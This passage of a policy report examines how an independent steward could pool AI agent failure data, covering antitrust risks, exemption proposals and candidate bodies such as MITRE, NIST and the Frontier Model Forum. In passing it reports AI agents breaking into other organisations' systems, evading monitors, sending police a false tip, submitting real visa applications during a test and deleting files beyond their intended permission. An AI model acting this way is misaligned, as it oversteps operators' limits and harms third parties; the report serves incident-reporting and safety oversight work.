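The government's case against RealPage concerns a less direct exchange. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department alleged that it fed competing landlords' private data into the recommendations, so that a landlord could benefit from a rival's data without seeing it. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The cases continue, and Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up*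 (2026) reports that the department has since reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. It also describes an official's advice that companies using such tools should know what data go in and where the outputs go. A steward should be able to state both for every study.

The 12-month rule applies to software that recommends prices, so a court need not apply it to failure counts. But it suggests that the old three-month limit may be too short for any commercially sensitive data.

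### Two designs for the same pool

The table compares two ways for a steward to report to its contributors.

| What a court would consider | Monthly figures by company | Delayed totals |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | A few weeks | Three months or more |
| Detail | Failures and usage for each product | Failure rates for broad types of task |
| Identity | Every company's name | At least five companies in each figure |
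| Audience | Contributors only | Contributors, with the main results public |
| Permitted use | Unrestricted | Safety work, with sales and pricing staff excluded |
| Antitrust risk | Serious | Fairly low |

Courts would probably judge both designs under the rule of reason, but only the second would be easy to defend, because its contributors could argue that they learned how to make better products while learning almost nothing about one another's business.

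The steward would still need current data with the companies' names attached, because it has to check the records and calculate rates. The legal risk comes mainly from what the steward passes on, so it can use each company's task count as a denominator and report only the combined failure rate.

Delay can make shared data less useful for safety, because a benchmark from last quarter could describe a model that its developer has already replaced. Urgent warnings can go out without delay because they don't need the sensitive figures. If a faulty order system misleads agents at four companies, the steward can describe the fault the same day without revealing which companies reported it or how many tasks their agents carried out.

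It is harder to solve the problem of having so few frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Suppose six of them contribute, with 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the market. Antitrust agencies often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 2,600

Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The pool would also break the old condition that no company account for more than 25% of a pooled statistic, since the largest developer would account for 40% of any total. The steward could instead weight the six developers' failure rates equally, at about 17% each, but a bad month at one of the smallest developers would then move the average as much as a bad month at the largest.

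Even an equally weighted average can reveal information about one company. Release dates are public, so if the average jumps in a month when only one developer released a model, the others can guess whose model caused it.

If deployers also contributed logs, a breakdown of failures by industry across fifty banks and shops would reveal little about any one of them. But a breakdown by model would still identify the developer, because each model has one maker, and analysts need that breakdown to find a faulty model. The steward could send such a result only to the developer concerned. That developer would have what it needed to fix the fault, but other developers would lose a useful comparison.

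### Why a joint delay is riskier

Companies can measure failures together while each still decides for itself what to sell. But if rivals agree to hold back a release, they limit what customers can buy, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this rule to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. A developer that decides on its own to pause runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. The risk grows with each feature that would make a joint pause effective, such as a firm commitment, checks on compliance and penalties for leaving, because each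 is also evidence of an agreement among competitors.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause in AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

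A pool does not depend on that defence. Its contributors would go on competing, each with better information about its own failures, so they would not be arguing that competition is too dangerous. They could lose this legal advantage if they used the steward's board to agree that nobody would release a new agent until the rate of wrongly deleted files had fallen. Felstead considers a version of the pause in which each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, and finds it more defensible but still risky, because one company's failure would stop another's work. A steward would do better to report the deletion rate and let each developer decide alone how to respond.

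AI companies can face a lawsuit over co-operation even when there has been no publicly visible pause. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown and an exemption that would let rivals work together on it. About two weeks later a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The lawsuit doesn't prove that the companies did this, but it shows how quickly talk of co-operation can lead to legal action.

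### What antitrust doubts kept out of the distillation talks

The companies' response to distillation is the most specific evidence that antitrust law limits safety co-operation. Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that Chinese developers had used deception to extract their models' answers on a large scale. By April the three were sharing information to detect this.

An attacker can spread its requests among several companies, so combining their records makes it easier to detect. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. By comparing hashes, two companies can tell that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

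In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Frontier Model Forum director Chris Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all because of antitrust concerns.

That caution has some basis in law. If three developers exchange signs of an attack, each can still decide for itself whom to serve. But a court might treat an agreement to refuse the same customers as a boycott, and an agreement to limit access to their new models as a restriction of output. The members of Meserole's organization would gain from an exemption, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his account is more useful than general complaints about uncertainty because it identifies a conversation that did not take place.

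### The case for more protection

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful co-operation, including the sharing of incidents and near misses. A company that expects to win may still want to avoid years in court, particularly when a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the harm from this deterrence is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon.

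Commentators' favourite example of antitrust fears limiting co-operation is weaker than the distillation case. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, and the International Center for Law & Economics repeats the suggestion. But a developer has an obvious commercial reason not to show its next model to its closest rival. Just Security also acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit co-operation. And carmakers have pooled data through PARTS since 2018 without a dedicated statute to protect them.

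In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would exempt some co-operation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information about listed dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes its operators' control. They could also agree to delay a release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the scope of the delay. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for a listed purpose. The bill would not protect exchanges of price or cost information.

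The bill would cover only some of a pool's purposes. Records of agents breaking into other companies' systems or evading their monitors would probably qualify, but records of a wrong order or bad advice about epilepsy tablets would not. Mixing the two might weaken the pool's protection, because the bill allows no more than "an insubstantial part" of an activity to serve other purposes. The steward could run separate programmes for severe risks and ordinary failures, and rely on existing law for the second.

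### The case against an exemption

Some critics think the companies want protection from competition. FTC chair Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, since the regulations could keep out new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

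Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, writes that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer some legal protection (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or prompt answers to companies' questions. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating releases, which is the hardest case, so their support for guidance probably applies at least as strongly to a pool used only to measure failures.

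The critics make a good case against a broad exemption, and a pool doesn't need one. Its contributors could accept that every agreement on prices, customers or release dates remains illegal. They would have the strongest case for requesting written confirmation that sharing a particular set of delayed totals is lawful.

### European law

A pool with European contributors or customers would also have to comply with Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their "object", meaning their nature, or by their effects. The distinction resembles the American one, but European law lets companies defend either kind of agreement by showing that it brings benefits consumers share, that the restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

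In the closest European precedent, tractor manufacturers in Britain exchanged registration data that showed each company's sales by model and area. The data contained no prices, but four companies had about 80% of the market, and the Commission found that the exchange restricted competition by making the market too transparent. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. Monthly AI usage figures broken down by named developer would look uncomfortably similar. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the Court added that exchanging confidential plans for future lending terms can be illegal by object even without a wider agreement.

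European officials seem no more supportive of a joint slowdown than American ones. The EU's antitrust chief said in September that competition among AI companies reduces risk. That view is compatible with a log pool that helps them compete on safety.

### Ways to get legal certainty

The table shows the main American routes for a pool.

| Route | What contributors would get | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
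| New guidelines | A general explanation of what the agencies consider lawful | States and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Review letter | The Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Also leaves states and private plaintiffs free to sue |
| Registration as a research venture | The rule of reason, and single rather than triple damages | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Exemption | A defence against every antitrust claim it covers | Needs an act of Congress |
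| Legal duty to contribute | Strong protection, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Also needs an act of Congress, and the pool is no longer voluntary |

A review letter from the Justice Department looks like the best place to start. Companies send the department a detailed plan, and it tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is a serious problem for researchers who find a dangerous flaw and want to tell a rival the next day. The delay matters less for a pool, which would take much longer than that to build and would have fairly stable rules. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a similar plan, a programme for exchanging information about cybersecurity in the energy industry. In Europe, companies normally have to assess their own agreements,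 but the Commission can issue an informal guidance letter on a new question.

Contributors could also register the pool under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers the joint collection and exchange of research information. The Act generally requires a formal contract, which a pool would have anyway. Just Security considers the Act unsuitable for fast, informal co-operation because of this requirement. The Act's protection excludes information about sales or costs that the venture does not reasonably need, so contributors would have to show that the steward needs task counts to calculate failure rates. This should be easy to show if the counts stay with the steward.

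Cybersecurity offers a precedent for issuing guidance first and legislating later. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cyber-threat information. Companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Writers at Just Security who helped to develop the AI bill think the exemption mostly clarified existing law. AI could follow a similar sequence, but the politics are harder because companies have asked for permission to slow down as well as to share information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, but that it had run into difficulty by September.

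Government approval would protect contributors much less than a law would. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they could fix prices because federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. Giving a regulator a seat on the steward's board would help show that the pool served safety, but contributors would still need rules on what data they could see.

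## Who could run the pool

No existing organisation could take on the whole job today. MITRE comes closest because it already does similar work for airlines and carmakers, but it has little legal protection for AI companies' records and depends heavily on American government funding. The AI industry's own bodies could start sooner, though outsiders would have less reason to trust their findings.

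### Eight tests for a steward

A steward has to satisfy companies that fear one another and a public that has little reason to trust any of them.

- Independence from contributors means that no company can suppress a finding about itself by outvoting the steward's staff or withholding its fee.
- A steward with no power to punish cannot fine contributors or block their products, and does not pass their records to an agency that can.
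- Technical skill means that the staff can read agent traces, check contributors' failure detectors and tell a faulty tool from a faulty model.
- Security matters even more than it does for airlines, since thieves would want a collection of methods that defeat several companies' safeguards.
- Stable funding has to outlast a grant or a government. ASIAS had existed for seven years when the industry adopted the first safety changes based entirely on its data.
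- Legal protection keeps the steward's analyses away from litigants and freedom-of-information requests.
- Reach means getting data from rival developers, from deployers and from more than one country.
- Public accountability means that outsiders can find out whether the steward does its job, and can replace its managers if it does not.

Some of these tests conflict, and independence and stable funding are probably the hardest to combine. If developers funded the steward in proportion to their market shares, and the largest had 40% of the market, the steward's managers would know that a harsh finding about its model could lose them 40% of their budget. Government money removes that pressure but can disappear for reasons unrelated to the steward's work. In April 2025, the federal contract under which MITRE runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities came within a day of expiring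 before the government extended it.

Accountability conflicts with legal protection. The public can more easily inspect an agency that answers freedom-of-information requests than a private body with sealed files, but contributors would prefer the sealed files. Relying on legal protection also limits the pool's reach, because a privilege granted by Congress does not bind a court in Germany. Skill and independence also conflict to some extent. Many of the people who can read an AI agent's trace well work for AI developers, so a steward that hires them will have analysts judging their former employers and perhaps their future ones.

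### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum already passes safety information between competing developers under the agreement that its six members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and poisoned training data.
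- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. A company could use a rival's report of a jailbreak to test its own model, improve its monitoring or generate training data that closes a known safety gap. General product development is not on the list. A steward's contracts would need a similar clause, because developers fear that rivals will train on their models' outputs.

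The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes the first year's results. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum says these exchanges supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as some questions about biology. The account gives no figures for how much the members shared or how many flaws they fixed, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works.

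To become a steward, the Forum would have to collect routine records as well as findings. It would also have to widen its scope, because the agreement covers only the most serious risks and not everyday errors such as an agent cancelling the wrong order. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to open channels to governments, but it does not mention the banks, shops and hospitals that see most of the outcomes.

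The Forum's lack of independence is the larger obstacle. Its members fund it and would also be the main contributors of logs to the pool. A separate board could approve the studies, but the members could still close the programme if they disliked the results.

### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would bring in many more companies. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft proposal on 4 August 2026 for the Open Secure AI Alliance. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies whose staff wrote it.

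Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would have to report any event in which an AI system got into another organisation's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report an event even if it believed the target was simulated. Anthropic's staff at first gave a similar explanation for their models' break-ins and later withdrew it.

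| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on fixes |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account of the draft. Members would also preserve the prompts, agent traces and tool calls from an incident, along with the identities, permissions and credentials the agent used. This rule could be as valuable as the reports because companies delete logs so quickly, but it would help only if somebody noticed the incident before the logs were deleted.

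The draft calls for neutral governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers". The exchange would look for recurring failures and recommend security controls. Some of the companies that drafted the proposal sell such controls, so the board would have to manage a conflict of interest.

SAFE has no safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But the Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed SAFE, had more than 120 members in August and did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Those three companies have some of the most serious incidents to report. In September the alliance's *AI security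 has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so it is best treated as a proposal.

The alliance includes large deployers, which the Forum's agreement lacks. Uber, for example, has contributed software that reconstructs the chain of causes behind an agent's actions, and runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 50 million sessions would appear about once every 250 days, so Uber could learn a lot from other companies' traces.

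SAFE's present design is modeled on an aviation system that collects reports, not on ASIAS. To run a pool, SAFE would have to ask members for routine traces, or at least for counts of ordinary sessions.

### The case for a public intermediary

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential reports from pilots and others about mistakes and close calls. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, once filed one after straying into controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. The system protected Accascina's identity, and filing promptly gave the pilot limited immunity for the accidental violation.

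Accascina argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that pilots tell the truth because their reports go to NASA, a public body with no power to punish them and no commercial interest in the result. SAFE's draft gives no role to such an institution. Accascina expects that companies close to the leading AI markets would define incidents around their own concerns, and the definitions would be hard to change once a trial project had used them.

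Accascina bases the warning on the history of ICANN, the private body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The US government published the plan that led to ICANN in 1998, but in Accascina's view the arrangement gained international legitimacy only in 2016. Accascina wants public institutions involved in SAFE from the start, helping to write its categories and spread its lessons, but without a veto or access to confidential reports.

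Accascina accepts the usual reply that industry can build such a system faster. The alliance launched on 27 July and published its draft eight days later, while an intergovernmental body could easily spend a year agreeing on its membership. Accascina advises continuing to build the system but settling public participation before the pilot begins.

ASIAS supports only part of Accascina's argument. Airlines give MITRE, the private non-profit that runs ASIAS, more sensitive data than ASRS receives, so the intermediary does not have to be a public body. It does seem to need to be non-commercial, and MITRE neither runs an airline nor sells aircraft.

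The immunity may also matter more than the host. Justin Flores made this point in a comment on Accascina's essay and doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the same deal. Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft's error on radar, whereas outsiders may never learn of an AI company's failure unless the company discloses it. A pilot therefore has a reason to report first that an AI company may lack. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists now. A telemetry pool would work a little more like radar, because the steward would receive routine sessions that no one had chosen to report, but the companies would still supply the logs.

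### MITRE

MITRE has been a trusted third party in several industries besides aviation and cars. In 2012 the US health department launched a partnership against health-care fraud, in which private insurers, state agencies and law enforcement gave their data to MITRE for analysis. MITRE puts the resulting savings at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also began running a centre where tax agencies and tax-filing companies compare signs of identity theft.

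These programmes are weaker precedents for an AI pool than they appear, because an insurer that reports a dishonest clinic is accusing somebody else, whereas an AI developer would be handing over evidence of its own failures. A 2015 project is a closer match. Three children's hospitals let MITRE analyse their data for factors linked to medication errors and to patients getting worse. MITRE says it could predict which patients would deteriorate, but a project with three hospitals is little guide to managing dozens of competitors.

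MITRE also works on AI incidents. It maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and in October 2024 it launched an initiative that lets organisations submit AI incidents and receive anonymised information about incidents elsewhere. The initiative gives MITRE some experience in the subject and industry contacts. But it collects reports of individual incidents, so MITRE would still have to negotiate access to routine telemetry and task counts.

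MITRE would need new memoranda with developers and deployers, a board to approve studies, and more analysts who understand AI agents. It would also have to convince contributors that it could protect their records. In April 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into one of its research networks. Few organisations could reliably keep out such attackers, so the breach need not disqualify MITRE, but it is a good reason for the companies to keep the conversations themselves.

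Foreign contributors may worry more about MITRE's other clients, since it runs research centres for the US government, including the Defense Department. A European bank might consider MITRE competent but still object to sending it traces of agents that handle customers' accounts.

### The reporting channels in Washington

The US government set up two processes in October 2026, and neither collects routine telemetry. The first comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices include limiting an agent's network access and preserving evidence, and the ninth is to notify the government.

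The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agencies count those as instructed. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practices also create channels for sending the three agencies information about near misses.

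The second process belongs to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's term for advanced AI. It first met on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In mid-November he was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

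The table gives the likely treatment of four events under three of these schemes.

| Event | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE | NIST, NSA and CISA practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model sends police a false tip during a test | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| A shop's agent cancels the wrong order | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
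| An agent completes a task without trouble | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The false tip probably counts under the agencies' practices, which cover unauthorised communication with outsiders and breaches of implicit limits. The shop's agent had permission to cancel orders, so it crossed no boundary when it cancelled the wrong one. None of the three schemes would collect records of successful tasks, which a steward needs to calculate a failure rate.

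NIST is the most plausible federal steward. Robusto argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* that NIST should host a national system for voluntary reports because it does not regulate companies, already runs a database of software vulnerabilities and has good relations with industry. Robusto wants Congress to guarantee confidentiality, since existing databases without such guarantees mostly hold cases the media have already covered.

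NIST has not taken on the role of steward. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, and *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. Because NIST is a federal body, the Stored Communications Act would also limit the customer records that companies could give it.

### A sponsor that can also block a model

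Robusto's argument for NIST depends on the agency having no regulatory power. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which in June 2026 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes such interventions as licensing in practice. A developer might reasonably fear that an official would use a record of its agents' break-outs to delay its next model.

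NIST has also become less independent of the White House. Staff at its AI centre, which tests models before release, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The task force would be a worse choice than NIST. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which could sue contributors. The task force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot grant companies lasting protection either.

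The task force's treatment of Anthropic in October may have made companies more cautious. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, found the real form online when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the State Department processed. The task force responded by warning all developers that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Officials had some reason to complain about the delay, but other companies also saw that a voluntary disclosure had led to a public warning.

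In November the task force took a gentler approach, urging federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). This is advice to agencies and does not stop private lawsuits. Twelve months would probably run out before a new pool produced much.

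A pool can work even if its sponsor has power over the contributors. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline, yet airlines contribute to ASIAS because law and contracts limit what the regulator can see and how it can use their data. Some AI developers already let federal agencies test unreleased models, which arguably requires more trust than supplying failure counts. On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House's nonbinding accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

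Government sponsorship alone would therefore probably reassure AI companies much less than it reassured airlines. It could still help if the government paid for the pool but received only combined results, as the road safety agency does in PARTS. Companies would want that limit written into a statute, since a later administration could abandon a promise.

### European and international bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models and receives reports of serious incidents. It has secure public funding and clear accountability. But contributors would care most about whether the steward can punish them, and the Commission can fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

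GovAI notes that European rules do not require an independent investigation after a company reports an incident. To become a steward, the Office would need a separate unit whose records its enforcement staff could not use, and companies might doubt that the two would stay separate. The Office would do better to use the pool's public findings or sponsor a European steward.

The UK AI Security Institute meets the criteria better. It is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release and with the developers' co-operation, and it cannot fine the developers. Its staff are among the few people outside the industry with long experience of testing advanced models. Its present work gives it access to models, but it would need new agreements to receive other companies' customer records. As part of a British ministry, it also depends on government funding and must answer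 freedom-of-information requests, although British law exempts some information that companies supply in confidence.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor and has published work towards a common reporting framework. It could help contributors in different countries agree on what counts as an incident. National courts generally cannot seize an intergovernmental organisation's files, a protection most of the other candidates lack. But the OECD has no comparable record of analysing companies' confidential logs, and it would have to create a new organisation inside itself to build that capacity. Accascina suggests that United Nations bodies could share the lessons with countries outside the main AI markets, which is a more realistic role for them than holding the data.

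### The AI Incident Database and a new body

The public AI Incident Database does not depend on developers for its material and has years of experience categorizing failures. To serve as steward, it would need secure systems, confidential contracts and a much larger staff, which would make it very different from the present database. It could more easily publish cases after another steward had removed the identifying details.

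Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a new central organisation that would receive reports of AI flaws from researchers, sort them by urgency and coordinate the response among the companies affected. According to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, this would help because existing channels are hard to find and use incompatible categories, and reporting a flaw to one developer does not speed up a report to another. This organisation would coordinate reports of known flaws, so it too would need a much wider remit to analyse routine telemetry.

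A new body chartered to run the pool could pass more of the tests than any existing candidate. One statute could forbid it to punish contributors, keep its analyses out of court, fund it through a mandatory levy and require public audits. It would start without staff, contributors or a record of keeping secrets, and it might wait a long time for the statute. The bill to give PARTS a legal basis has stalled, even though PARTS already exists and has industry support. Chartering the body under ordinary non-profit law would take much less time, but that charter could not keep its analyses out of court or impose the levy.

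### Dividing the work

The table rates each candidate in its current form. "Attacks only" refers to the limited protection provided by the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The last row describes what a well-written charter could achieve.

| Candidate | Independent | Cannot punish | Skill | Security | Funding | Legal protection | Reach | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
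| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Attacks only | Partly | No |
| SAFE | Partly | Yes | Partly | Untested | Untested | Attacks only | Partly | Partly |
| MITRE | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Attacks only | Partly | Partly |
| NIST | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| White House task force | Yes | No | No | Untested | No | No | Partly | Partly |
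| EU AI Office | Yes | No | Partly | Untested | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| OECD | Yes | Yes | No | Untested | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| New chartered body | Yes | Yes | Must hire | Untested | Needs a levy | Needs a statute | Untested | Yes |

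Some ratings matter more than others. A steward can widen its reach over time, but companies are unlikely to give candid records to a body that can fine them. MITRE and the UK institute have no outright failures in the table. MITRE has long experience of holding competitors' data, while the institute knows more about how advanced models behave.

The work can be split between organisations. The one that holds the data mainly needs security and legal protection, and the one that analyses them needs skill and independence. The board that governs the work needs accountability and enough support from contributors that they stay in the pool.

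In the US, MITRE could hold event records and counts while conversations stayed with the companies. A European non-profit could do the same for European contributors and exchange totals with MITRE, which would avoid most transfers of personal data. Analysts from the UK institute or a university could work with both. The board could include developers, deployers and representatives of users, with no group holding a majority, and a government official could attend without a vote. The OECD and NIST could supply common definitions. The auditors that developers have agreed to hire could check whether a company's logs were complete.

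In the earlier example of the hospital whose agent deleted a patient's appointments, MITRE would receive the event record and an analyst would use it to write a search. Contributors would run the search only after the board approved it, and the board would never see a patient's conversation. For urgent hazards, the board would have to approve some kinds of search in advance, because waiting for its next meeting could leave other hospitals exposed.

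Under this division, every handover needs a contract and creates another place where data could leak, and if a warning arrives late, each body can blame the others. An AI pool could reasonably start with the simpler split that ASIAS uses, between MITRE and a board, and bring in outside analysts once contributors had taken part in a few studies from start to finish.

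## From findings to fixes

A pool makes AI safer only if somebody acts on what the steward finds. Airlines and the FAA have a standing team that adopts safety measures and tracks them, and the FAA can order a change if nobody agrees to one. The AI industry has no equivalent of either. Even in aviation, warning signs were in the data for years before a collision in Washington killed 67 people.

### A permission fault at three companies

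Suppose an accountancy firm, a travel agency and a clinic use the same connector, a program that gives their AI agents access to a file-storage service. Each company has given its agent a permission called "organise files", which its staff understand to mean moving and renaming documents. In three months of traces, the steward finds 46 cases in which an agent permanently deleted a file. The agents run on different developers' models, so the connector is the likely cause.

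The steward first checks the finding with the three contributors, who can see the full sessions. Their staff find that in six cases an employee had separately allowed the deletion, which leaves 40 cases. The steward then creates a test account, grants it only "organise files" and has an agent try to delete a file permanently. The deletion succeeds, which is better evidence about the cause than another hundred traces would be.

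The steward should tell the connector's maker first, because the maker can repair the fault and knows which customers have granted the permission. It can pass the steward's advice to all of them, including those outside the pool. These customers should switch off the permission and keep records of their recent sessions as evidence.

A warning can help even if nobody enforces it. Near Washington, helicopters often set off collision alarms in airliners, but most of the helicopter operators did not know this. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one of them changed its procedures when it found out. The Board, which investigates accidents, has asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in such events while the relevant data still exist.

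The maker could then remove deletion from the permission, which would protect every customer. Until it does, the companies could have an employee approve each permanent deletion. Developers could also train their models to ask before destroying a file, but that would take longer and leave the permission too broad. The steward can recommend a fix, though antitrust law makes it safer for each company to decide alone whether to adopt it.

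Someone also has to confirm that the repair worked. The steward can repeat its test on the new version within minutes, but it needs the failure rate to tell whether the three companies have installed that version. The 40 deletions occurred in 20 million file operations, or 2 per million. At that rate, the next 500,000 operations would produce one deletion on average, with a 37% chance of none, so the steward would learn little from a report of none. Over 1.5 million operations, roughly a week's use, that chance falls to 5%.

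Finally, the steward publishes a lesson that makers of other tools can use: permission to rearrange files should not include permission to destroy them.

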